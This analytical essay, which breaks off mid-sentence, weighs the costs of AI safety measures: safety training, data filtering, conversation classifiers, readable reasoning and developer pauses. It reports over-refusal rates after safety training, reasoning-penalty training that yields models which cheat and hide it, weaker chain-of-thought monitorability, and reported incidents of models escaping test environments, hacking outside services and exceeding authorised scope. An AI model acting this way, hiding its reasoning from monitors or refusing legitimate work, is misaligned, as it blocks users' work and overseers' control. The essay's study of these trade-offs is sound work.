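Training starts with a short warm-up on 100 harmful prompts. A stronger model has written the responses, each of which assesses the request, explains what is wrong with it, refuses and offers a safe alternative. The researchers then select prompts of moderate difficulty, because a model learns little from prompts it already handles well. In the main stage the model writes several responses to each prompt and another model, GPT-4o, grades them. It rewards responses that

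- examine the safety of the request in their reasoning
- contain nothing harmful in the reasoning or the answer
- reach an answer that agrees with the reasoning
- offer something useful.

The researchers call these rewards "verifiable", but the word is looser here than in maths or programming, where a computer can check the result.

SAVeR² has its own projection step. With g_s for the safety gradient and g_r for the reasoning gradient, it replaces g_s with

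g̃_s = g_s − [min(0, ⟨g_s, g_r⟩) / ‖g_r‖²] g_r

The correction is zero unless the two gradients conflict. In the two-parameter example, if the reasoning gradient is (1, 0), the safety gradient (3, 4) is unchanged because the step also helps reasoning. If the reasoning gradient is (−1, 0), the safety gradient becomes (0, 4). The earlier method would remove the 3 in both cases, losing some useful training in the first.

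Sun and colleagues tested three small reasoning models from DeepSeek, averaging several safety tests and five tests of maths, coding and knowledge:

| Parameters | Safety before | Safety after | General ability before | General ability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 31.0 | 82.7 | 45.9 | 47.4 |
| 7 billion | 44.0 | 92.8 | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| 14 billion | 65.8 | 94.3 | 73.4 | 73.8 |

They also trained DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. On a test where the model had often reached safe answers through poor reasoning, the share of safe answers rose from 94.6 to 98.8 percent, and the share with sound safety reasoning rose from 38.0 to 73.0 percent. Its MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

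These are good results, but the claim that the method eliminates the tax is too strong. The mathematical guarantee holds only to a first approximation. The baseline is also too lenient, because SAVeR² gives the model extra practice at maths and coding, which a careless rival could give its own model without the safety training. If scores stay level, the practice may have raised them by about as much as the safety training lowered them.

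The clearest drawback is over-refusal. In three tests designed to provoke mistaken refusals, the original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7 percent of legitimate requests, and after SAVeR² it refused 47.7 percent. That version's safety scores match those in the main results, so it appears to be the same model that kept its reasoning ability. Adding harmless prompts to the training reduced over-refusal to 22.3 percent but lowered safety by about 3 points. Ordinary users send fewer such borderline requests, so they would see fewer mistaken refusals.

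### Changing what the model reads

Safety training is meant to suppress knowledge that the model already has, and anyone who can download the model can train it further to bring that knowledge back. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed text related to biological weapons from the pretraining data. They used harmless but related questions as a stand-in for dangerous ones.

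Their filter first searches each document for terms from a blocklist. Over 90 percent of documents contain too few of these terms to need further checks. In the two-stage version, a small language model then reads the remaining documents and decides which to remove. This took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. The unfiltered model answered about 50 percent of the multiple-choice biology questions correctly, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing. The filtered models had little of this knowledge, and the researchers observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

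The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant biology text, whereas attackers can usually undo earlier protections within several hundred steps. But a filtered model can still use dangerous information that it finds through a search tool or a user pastes into the prompt. Adding a technique that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material helped prevent this, although no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

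Filtering training data weakens abilities related to the removed material. A model that knows little about how viruses spread between mammals is less useful to a vaccine researcher, though the loss will hardly show up in a test of general ability. It hardly matters to most customers, so filtering is one of the safeguards against misuse that reduce performance the least. Its drawback is that a developer has to decide what to filter before the most expensive stage of training.

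*Alignment Pretraining* describes the opposite approach of adding text. The researchers suspected that models learn to predict misbehaviour from AI because their training data contains so much about it, in science fiction as well as safety research. They generated documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and chooses well, and made these about 1 percent of the training data. They tested the model on scenarios with two possible actions, one of which would help it avoid shutdown, gain resources or deceive someone. The share of misaligned choices fell from 45 to 9 percent, and from 40 to 6 percent on questions from sources that the added documents didn't cover. Removing most discussion of AI from the data helped less, lowering the share from 45 to 31 percent on the first set of questions.

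Most of the benefit survived later training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the finished model made misaligned choices 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the baseline. Average capability fell from 49 to 45 on a 100-point scale, but scores on two reasoning tests each fell by 11 points. Adding the documents only towards the end of pretraining reduced the average loss to about 2 points. It is also far more practical, because each full run took roughly 20,000 processor-hours. The researchers had the resources for only one run per version, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

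### The case for a negative tax

*The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) proposes that alignment could make a system more capable, which would be better than the zero tax that the LessWrong entry *Alignment Tax* treats as the best possible case. Companies would then adopt alignment out of self-interest, and a developer that skipped it would fall behind. The main example is RLHF. GPT-4 is both more useful and better aligned than its pretrained base model, and the leading companies all use RLHF because their products would be worse without it. The post also cites process supervision, which rewards each step of a model's reasoning as well as its final answer, and credits it for the improved safety of OpenAI's o1. One commenter replied that OpenAI's public documentation doesn't confirm that o1 used it.

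The RLHF example has the same baseline problem as InstructGPT, because it compares GPT-4 with a pretrained model rather than a helpful-only one. As another commenter pointed out, a company could ask its raters to reward only helpfulness, and the resulting model would probably be at least as capable.

Supporters also think some safety methods might make AI more capable. A sceptic in the comments argued that an agent must do worse at its own goal if it also has to serve someone else's. Judd Rosenblatt, chief executive of AE Studio, answered that developers could build other people's interests into the agent's own goals. He suspects that many social skills depend on such concern for others, so an agent without it would be less capable. This is still a conjecture, and it is more plausible for an AI that negotiates or manages people than for one that designs chips.

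*Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* makes a commercial version of the argument. It counts an investment as an alignment tax if a company expects it to help align transformative AI but to lose money over the next 3 to 12 months. An investment is a windfall if the company expects it to help alignment and make money over that period. Companies find only some of the available windfalls, because start-ups rarely look more than a few months ahead and keep their discoveries secret, so the post recommends finding and publicising more of them. Its example is Elicit, the author's own company, which sells an AI research assistant that divides a task into small steps people can check. Elicit's customers stake their reputations on the answers, so transparency makes the product more valuable.

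Windfalls are worth looking for because companies will adopt profitable safety methods without being forced to. They are most likely where customers can see the benefit, as Elicit's customers can. Customers have much less reason to pay for protection against a disaster that would mostly hurt other people.

### Why some trade-off remains

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2021 that trade-offs between safety and capability are unavoidable. His examples don't depend on any particular training method. An AI that waits for people to approve its plans works more slowly. An AI with money, extra computers and unrestricted internet access can do more, but it can also do more damage if it is misaligned.

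His example of testing before release answers the case for a negative tax. Some testing improves the product because the team learns how the system behaves. The tax on that testing is negative, and every competent developer does it. Beyond a certain point, the same staff and computers would do more for capability elsewhere, so the tax on further testing is positive. A positive tax therefore remains unless the amount of testing that is best for the product is also enough for safety. *The case for a negative alignment tax* concedes much of this, accepting that developers would still face choices between a little more performance and a little more alignment even if a new technique improved both.

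Byrnes would reject a method with a trade-off only if no amount of extra time, money or computing power could make up for the lost ability, and if the resulting system were also too weak to help with safety research. Otherwise, the lower the tax the better. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* examines a model in which a developer will give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and chooses the measures that add the most safety for the usefulness lost. In that model, a method that reduces usefulness less leaves room for additional safeguards. Redwood Research cautions that developers don't always choose in this way.

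### Testing a claim that a method is free

Before relying on a method that supposedly doesn't reduce performance, a developer or regulator should check how large a model it has been shown to work on. The experiments on averaging, projection and pretraining data used models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the alignment tax on a frontier model could be larger or smaller. SAVeR² has the best evidence on scale, but the main results for its largest model include only one test of general ability, on which the model's score fell.

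The claim also needs confirmation from researchers who didn't invent the method and who choose their own tests. Averaging seemed to have almost no downside when its proponents measured whether a judge preferred the answers, but a much larger one when another team measured how the model handled harmful requests in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*. That team was promoting a rival method, so its test wasn't neutral either. The two pretraining studies can't confirm each other, because O'Brien worked on both and the second takes its unfiltered baseline from the first.

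Finally, the method has to address the failure that matters. Filtering the training data is more relevant than a perfect refusal score if the danger is that someone will download a model and retrain it to help make a weapon. But neither filtering out biology nor improving refusals does much to stop a highly capable AI from deceiving the people in charge of it. *Alignment Pretraining* comes closest to addressing that problem, but it tests a small model by having it choose between two described actions, which is far easier than behaving well through a long task with real opportunities to cheat. The added documents also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely. To show that a remedy for deception doesn't reduce performance, researchers would have to test it on a model capable of deceiving them and measure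 both the model's honesty and its usefulness.

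## Measuring the cost of safeguards on models in use

A developer pays for safety training once per model, but the safeguards around the finished model run every time somebody uses it. They use computing power, refuse some legitimate requests and withhold certain abilities from most customers. A developer that wants to be able to check its model's reasoning may also have to give up some cheaper ways of training and building it. These drawbacks are in addition to any performance the model lost in safety training.

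### Filters that read every conversation

A classifier here is a separate AI system that reads the exchange between a user and the main model and blocks it if it looks dangerous. Developers use classifiers because safety training alone leaves a model open to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past its refusals. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the system Anthropic built for its Claude models. A language model generates example conversations based on a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, called the "constitution", and the classifiers learn from these conversations. One classifier checks what the user typed, and another checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut it off partway.

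The prototype's designers put security first, and it refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The team then expanded the list of permitted topics, reset the thresholds and switched to smaller classifiers. In automated tests with questions about chemical weapons, the improved system blocked 95 percent of jailbreak attempts, while the same model without classifiers blocked 14 percent. The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 ordinary ones, though Anthropic acknowledges that this rise was not statistically significant.

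The 0.38 figure applies only to a filter for chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues used the same methods to also cover biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the filter wrongly refused about 1.74 percent of traffic. A low rate for one narrow filter is therefore a poor guide to the total for a developer that must guard against several kinds of misuse.

A year later, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) greatly reduced the computing power the system needs. They first replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange" classifier, which reads the answer together with the question. This was more secure but took 50 percent more computing power than the earlier design. They then put a linear probe in front of it. The probe calculates a danger score from numbers the main model has already computed while writing its answer, so it adds almost no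 work. Only the exchanges with a high score, about 5.5 percent of traffic, go on to the larger classifier.

The finished system uses 3.5 percent as much computing power as the earlier design. If the earlier design added 23.7 percent to the cost of running a model, the new one adds about 0.8 percent, which fits the roughly 1 percent reported in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

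Refusals fell by less than Anthropic's summary suggests. Anthropic reports an 87 percent drop, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent, but the older figure is a rise in refused conversations in a small sample, while the newer one is the share of all queries the system flagged in a month of real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues also give a rate of 0.073 percent for the earlier design on production queries, and measured against that, refusals fell by just under a third. The new rate includes any requests that deserved a refusal, so the share of legitimate requests refused should be somewhat below 0.05 percent.

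### From percentages to dollars

To compare computing with refusals, a developer has to put both in the same unit. The extra cost per million requests is

1,000,000 × (h × c + r × v)

where h is the added computing as a fraction, c is the computing cost of one request, r is the share of requests the safeguard wrongly refuses, and v is the loss from each wrongful refusal.

Developers rarely publish c, but the price they charge can be used as an estimate. Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, a request with 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 3.5 cents, and a million such requests cost $35,000. This probably overstates c, because the price has to cover more than computing.

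The value of v is a matter of judgement. If the customer doesn't mind the refusal and drops the request, the developer loses a sale of 3.5 cents. If the refusal interrupts a professional's work, the loss to that person could be many dollars. The table shows results for v at $5 and $20, rounded to the nearest $50, with every refused request counted as legitimate.

| | Earlier design | Exchange classifier | Finished 2026 system |
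|---|---|---|---|
| Added computing | 23.7% | 35.6% | 1% |
| Requests refused | 0.073% | 0.038% | 0.050% |
| Computing cost per million requests | $8,300 | $12,450 | $350 |
| Refusals per million requests | 730 | 380 | 500 |
| Total if each refusal costs $5 | $11,950 | $14,350 | $2,850 |
| Total if each refusal costs $20 | $22,900 | $20,050 | $10,350 |

If each wrongful refusal costs $5, refusals account for about 30 percent of the earlier design's total cost and 88 percent of the finished system's. Computing costs more than refusals in the finished system only if a wrongful refusal costs less than 70 cents. Engineers have made this kind of filter so cheap to run that its cost now depends mostly on whom it refuses and what those users were trying to do.

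### Who gets refused

Over-refusal most affects people whose legitimate work resembles misuse. Sharma and colleagues found that the rise in mistaken refusals was more noticeable on chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic. Legitimate work and misuse overlap even more in computer security, because a defender looking for a flaw in a company's software may need the same help as an attacker. Many defenders have faced high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

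A model can become less likely to refuse requests while the safeguards around it interrupt users more. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's flagship model, is less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests or add needless warnings. Those results come from tests of the model without its surrounding safeguards. Two days earlier, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) had warned customers that the safeguards would at first create more friction than the company ultimately intends. The safeguards can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long tasks and tasks with no obvious connection to security.

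The announcement gives no rate for these interruptions, and the cost of each one depends on how the customer accesses the model. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the monitor may ask the user to review an action before the work continues. If a company has built Astra into its own software, the task stops. If an agent has been running for several hours by then, the customer may lose the work and still have to pay for the computing, so v is much higher than for a refused question.

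### What the restricted versions leave out

With some safeguards, the developer withholds a whole ability from most customers and gives it to a few it trusts. The loss in value is the share of use affected multiplied by how much less the restricted version is worth for that use.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 allow an unusually clean comparison because they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5, but an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead when Fable 5's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival. Mythos 5 has the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, and at launch Anthropic released it to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

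Anthropic's early data showed that an older model, Opus 4.8, was used in fewer than 5 percent of Fable 5 sessions. Suppose it handled 5 percent of all use, and its answers were worth 40 percent less to the customers who received them. The loss would be 0.05 × 0.4, or 2 percent of the product's value. That average is modest, but biologists lose much more, because they pay for Fable 5 and Anthropic set it to pass most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. In blind comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's hypotheses in molecular biology to those of Opus-class models about 80 percent of the time.

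The 5 percent figure also covers only people who chose to use Fable 5, so it leaves out any laboratory that read the restrictions and decided against it.

Customers bear a further cost in confidentiality. To help detect misuse, Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* points out that this overrides earlier agreements under which Anthropic kept nothing. A hospital or law firm that depended on such an agreement may be unable to use the model at all. (Forrester also refers to "silent" downgrades to the older model, but Anthropic says it informs users each time.)

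OpenAI divides access to GPT-6 Astra in a similar way. The version for ordinary customers helps with defensive tasks such as checking code for flaws, but it blocks advanced work such as creating exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. At launch, only a small group of testers could use the model's full abilities. OpenAI planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, a tier of its programme for approved defenders.

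Figures for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) give an idea of how much such tiers withhold. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of requests for advanced security work, and 2.0 percent with Daybreak Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version with further training for vetted specialists, completed 95.0 percent.

The gap of more than 90 points overstates what most defenders lose, because the test measures willingness to help with the riskiest requests and defenders also need ability on everyday ones. When OpenAI asked the models to find flaws in software and write reports on them, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the specialist version. The loss is nearly total for someone whose job is to build exploits for authorised tests, but may be small for someone who reviews code. Specialists who qualify for access must verify their identity,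 accept limits on what they may do and, if they hold individual accounts, use a hardware security key.

The developer loses sales. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream, yet the company is withholding its best security product from that market. The staggered launch also annoyed people with no interest in hacking. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* describes users' frustration and an apology from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

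### The price of readable reasoning

A reasoning model's written reasoning gives developers another safeguard. A monitor, usually a second AI model, can read it for signs that the first model is cheating or exceeding its instructions. Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing from its written reasoning and actions. The cost of preserving it is sometimes called the monitorability tax, and much of that cost is savings the developer gives up.

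Developers who want to keep a model's reasoning informative have to give up a training shortcut, which is to penalise the model whenever a monitor spots cheating in its reasoning. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) summarises a 2025 finding by Baker and colleagues that this penalty can produce a model that cheats and hides it. Without the shortcut, developers lose a plentiful and nearly free source of feedback. They must instead catch cheating from the model's actions and results, or repair the training tasks that reward it, and both take more work.

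The rule against training on reasoning also excludes some remedies for the performance tax. Sun and colleagues' SAVeR², for example, rewards a model partly for what it writes in its reasoning. A developer that adopts it may lose less performance but make the model's reasoning harder to monitor. Following the rule may not be enough to keep reasoning monitorable, however. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout* also cites work by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, who found that training on final answers alone can make a model's reasoning less revealing.

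Another cost is computing power. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan and colleagues found that models are generally easier to monitor when they reason at greater length. A developer can take advantage of this by running a smaller model and letting it reason for longer, until it does as well as a larger one. The computing needed to write a token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so the tax is

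(small model's parameters × its tokens) ÷ (large model's parameters × its tokens) − 1

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model with 50 billion parameters needs 3,000 tokens to match what a model with 100 billion parameters does in 1,000. The smaller model uses 1.5 times as much computing power, a tax of 50 percent. If it needed only 2,000 tokens, the tax would be zero.

OpenAI's experience with Astra suggests that the pull in the other direction is strong. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, OpenAI states that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. It used the tests designed by Guan and colleagues, in which one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The score depends on how often the monitor recognises the behaviour it is looking for and how often it correctly reports that the behaviour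 is absent.

According to the system card, most of the decline comes from Astra writing less. Its reasoning is shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, which leaves the monitor with less evidence. The gap narrows when Astra reasons at greater length, but it persists in two of the test settings. Monitors given only the model's actions did better with Astra than with its predecessor, but those given everything generally did worse.

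Developers can recover some of the lost monitorability by paying for longer reasoning. At the Fable 5 rate used earlier, an extra 500 tokens of reasoning per request would cost $25,000 per million requests, about 70 times as much as the finished classifier system. Longer reasoning often improves the answers too, so the tax is only what the developer spends on reasoning beyond the length that customers would want anyway.

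Keeping a model's reasoning readable can also rule out an efficient design. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, a kind of network that passes its internal results through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more of its thinking without writing anything down. The safety experts Fortune spoke to feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning, though they weren't necessarily worried about Astra itself. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) had already warned that changes in architecture or training could make reasoning impossible to monitor. The paper proposes having a language model score whether a person could follow the written reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. A developer could use such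 scores to see how much monitorability it gives up for each gain in efficiency.

Finally, running the monitor takes compute. OpenAI checks all of Astra's work with outside tools for customers, and says only that this comes at "significant compute cost".

### Costs that published figures miss

Computing is the easiest cost to measure, but comparing safeguards on computing alone may lead to the wrong choice. The exchange classifier needs 50 percent more computing power than the earlier design but refuses about half as many requests. In the worked example, it is the cheaper of the two if a wrongful refusal costs more than about $12, roughly what a few minutes of a specialist's time costs.

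Counting only refused requests can also miss the biggest loss, which is the other business of customers who leave. Suppose a chemical company sends 50,000 of the million requests, and the filter refuses 400 of them. At 3.5 cents each, the refused requests are worth $14. If the refusals drive the company to move all its work to a competitor, the developer loses $1,750 in sales, or 125 times as much. To detect this, a developer would have to compare how many customers leave after many refusals with how many leave after few. Customers have less reason to leave when every leading model refuses the same work, as security specialists complain, but a single capable rival with looser filters would give them somewhere better to go.

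Nearly all the figures here come from companies describing their own products. *Constitutional Classifiers++* appeared in the proceedings of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, but all its core contributors work at Anthropic, and reviewers don't normally inspect a company's traffic. Outside groups, including the British and American government AI institutes, tested how well versions of the classifiers resist attack, but those tests don't measure how many chemists with legitimate questions the classifiers turn away. The figures could be biased in either direction, because a company has reason to understate the burden of safeguards when it is selling a model and to overstate it when a legislature proposes to require them.

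Outside evaluators can measure the effect of safeguards when a developer offers two versions of one model and gives them access to both. They could send the same legitimate security questions to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and have specialists grade the answers without knowing which version produced them. The difference in grades, weighted by how often customers ask such questions, would provide an estimate of how much the safeguards reduce the quality of the answers those customers receive.

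## Estimating the delay that safety work adds

The delay that safety work adds is the difference between the date a model is ready and the date it would have been ready without that work. Nobody observes the second date, so most estimates use the developer's schedule instead. Those estimates leave out the time taken by any safety work that was on the schedule from the start, even though a careless rival would have skipped that work too.

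### Delays that developers have reported

The oldest figures are Leike's for InstructGPT: nine months for the first human-feedback pipeline, later falling to three months. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* lists seven steps, from collecting prompts to testing the result with human judges. Developers take these steps one after another, so a larger team can shorten the process only to a limited extent. Nine months overstates the delay compared with a careless rival, though, because much of the work taught the model to follow instructions, which the rival's customers would also want.

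By 2026 developers were delaying whole models. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but gave it only to selected organisations, so they could fix important software before attackers had a tool for exploiting it. In *Claude Mythos*, the AI commentator thezvi calls it the first model since OpenAI's GPT-2 that a developer initially kept from the public altogether. In October Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Tech Trenches, a blog critical of Anthropic, quotes this and complains that it came months after the fact.

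Outsiders can confirm about half of those four months. Anthropic published Mythos Preview's test results on 7 April and released Fable 5, a public model of the same class, nine weeks later on 9 June. The February date comes from Amodei. Safety may not explain the whole delay. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* (2026) argues that a shortage of computing power probably influenced the decision. The danger is easier to believe because, as thezvi points out, the biggest technology and security firms were cooperating with Anthropic, and the effort would quickly have backfired if the flaws weren't real.

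OpenAI delayed only parts of its work. In July its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an AI company, and four other services. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. Smaller training runs and product work continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI held back one large training run until 28 August, and some smaller experiments for longer.

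On 7 August OpenAI announced that it would slow the development of Astra until it had safeguards for the model's hacking ability. Astra came out on 3 September, so the announced slowdown lasted at most 27 days. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the timing of the release was already unclear, so it is harder to tell how much the slowdown delayed the model. OpenAI says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure.

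Another pause followed in September. An internal model that was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog used a gap in network filtering to consult an outside chatbot. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, but the run didn't stop automatically as expected and continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI said the pause came at a competitive cost, according to Business Standard, but again gave no figure.

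OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had found several vulnerabilities in the company's internal systems during a pilot review. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the two organisations had not verified OpenAI's repairs. So there is outside evidence that the systems needed work, but the dates of the pause and the judgement that the safeguards are now good enough come from OpenAI.

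Some delays have no end date. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A cancellation like this may add a longer delay than any of the pauses, but nobody can measure it until the company releases a replacement.

### Anthropic's postponement and its waiting period

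On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would begin pretraining its next frontier model in January instead of November. The company wanted at least six more weeks to improve security and alignment. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, no particular incident prompted the decision. Amodei said he would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

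Investors had already read about this delay in October. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic disclosed in the filing for its stock-market listing that it had put off pretraining by more than a month. This is the same delay, so a total for the year should include it only once. In the filing, Anthropic gives a narrower reason for it, which is to protect the model's weights (its parameters) and other intellectual property from theft. Even a company unconcerned with safety would want some of that protection for commercial reasons, so not all of the six weeks belongs in the alignment tax.

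In the same filing, Anthropic warned that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of Amodei's announcement. That is weak evidence that investors disagreed, because MSCI was adding the company to its global stock indexes that day and many funds had to buy the shares.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training starts. It still accepts that the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Independent evaluators inside the company could check the dates if they had access to its internal schedules. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised such evaluators employee-level access, but thezvi finds that the companies have so far provided less.

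Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model in research meant to make future models more capable, but safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to impose a longer waiting period on every frontier developer. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic decides which work counts as safety research, and that the company hasn't said that anyone will check its compliance.

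The waiting period should cost much less than 14 days of progress, because researchers can go on using older models. METR's work inside Anthropic makes it possible to estimate a ceiling. It reported in November that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that roughly 80 percent of the speed-up probably came from its own use of AI. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 2, the pace without AI would be about 1.2. Two weeks without any AI help would then produce

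14 × 1.2/2 = 8.4 days

of progress at the new pace, a loss of 5.6 days. METR's range for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3 times, which puts the loss between 2.6 and 7.5 days if the 80 percent share stays the same. The true loss is probably lower, unless the new model is a far better researcher than its predecessors.

### When a pause becomes a delay

A two-week pause delays the next model by two weeks only if the other work has to wait for the paused work. If engineers can prepare data or run smaller experiments in the meantime, the delay is shorter. Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель*, a Russian article on Amodei's announcement, reports a footnote in which he writes that smaller-scale work will recover some of the time lost in Anthropic's six-week pause, but far from all of it.

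The delay can also outlast the pause. When OpenAI described its two-week pause in August, a significant number of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems. A team that needed one of those jobs lost more than two weeks.

Permanent safeguards add time even without a pause. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. Suppose a reinforcement-learning run takes ten weeks, uses half its computing power to generate the model's attempts at tasks, and the company has no spare processors. Monitoring those attempts adds 20 percent to half of the work, or 10 percent in total, so the run takes 11 weeks. Three such runs in a row would add three weeks, more than the two-week pause did, without any announcement. Sam Altman seems to have this kind of overhead in mind when he writes that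 monitoring and safety cases (documented arguments that a system is safe) are expensive and that AI progress should be slower than it could be, as Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026) reports.

### Comparing a delay with a lead

A delay changes who arrives first only if it is longer than the developer's lead. Amodei estimates that the top US developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months, which is why he calls six weeks "substantial".

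It helps to convert time into capability too. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses a statistical method that estimates how hard each test is and how able each model is at the same time, so that models needn't all have taken the same tests. Epoch reported in September that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year. A delay of w weeks therefore corresponds to

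14 × w/52

index points, which for six weeks is about 1.6. The table applies this to the delays above and takes "a few months" to mean three. It assumes that the whole of each pause turns into delay.

| Delay | Length | Index points | Share of a 3-month lead | Share of a 6-month lead | Share of a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | 11 days | 0.4 | 12% | 6% | 3% |
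| OpenAI's August pause | 2 weeks | 0.5 | 15% | 8% | 4% |
| Anthropic's postponed pretraining | 6 weeks | 1.6 | 46% | 23% | 12% |
| Mythos, by Amodei's account | 4 months | 4.7 | 133% | 67% | 33% |
| First InstructGPT pipeline | 9 months | 10.5 | 300% | 150% | 75% |

On these figures, none of the 2026 delays would have let a typical Chinese developer catch up, but the Mythos delay was long enough to erase a typical lead over an American rival.

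How much of its lead Anthropic lost with Mythos depends on how one measures the lead. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, estimated Mythos's score on Epoch's scale and concluded that it was only narrowly ahead of OpenAI's models. If so, 4.7 points would have been more than the whole lead. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubts that Naam's comparison means anything, though thezvi thinks it probably does. The lead also varies widely by benchmark. In Anthropic's own results, Mythos beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by 20 points on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, but by less than 2 points on GPQA Diamond, a science test. A lead of several months is plausible for programming but doubtful for science questions, where both models scored close to the maximum.

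Among models that the public could use, no developer had a lead that it could use for safety work. R&D World reports that in April OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for first place on an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. (Its points are on a different scale from Epoch's, so the 1.6 doesn't apply here.) When two developers are tied, even an 11-day delay can decide which releases the better model first.

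China's lag is also uncertain. Amodei now estimates it at six to 12 months. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* reports a similar estimate from January 2025, when he judged that the Chinese company DeepSeek had nearly matched American models seven to ten months older. A more recent comparison suggests a shorter lag. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on 4 November, came within 0.6 points of GPT-6 Astra, then two months old, on the Respan Index. One index is thin evidence for such a large claim, and the article is a hostile commentary on Anthropic's slowdown. But if the lag is two months, a six-week delay would use up about 70 percent of it.

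All of these comparisons use released models. Freedom Bunker also repeats a report that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold unreleased models far more capable than anything they sell. If the report is true, their lead over a Chinese developer could be longer than public scores indicate, and the gap between the two companies could be almost any size.

### How long the delay could become

The delays of 2026 are short beside Yudkowsky's 2017 estimate that a careful AGI project would take at least 50 percent or two years longer than a reckless one, whichever is less. If the reckless project takes time T, the careful one needs a head start of at least

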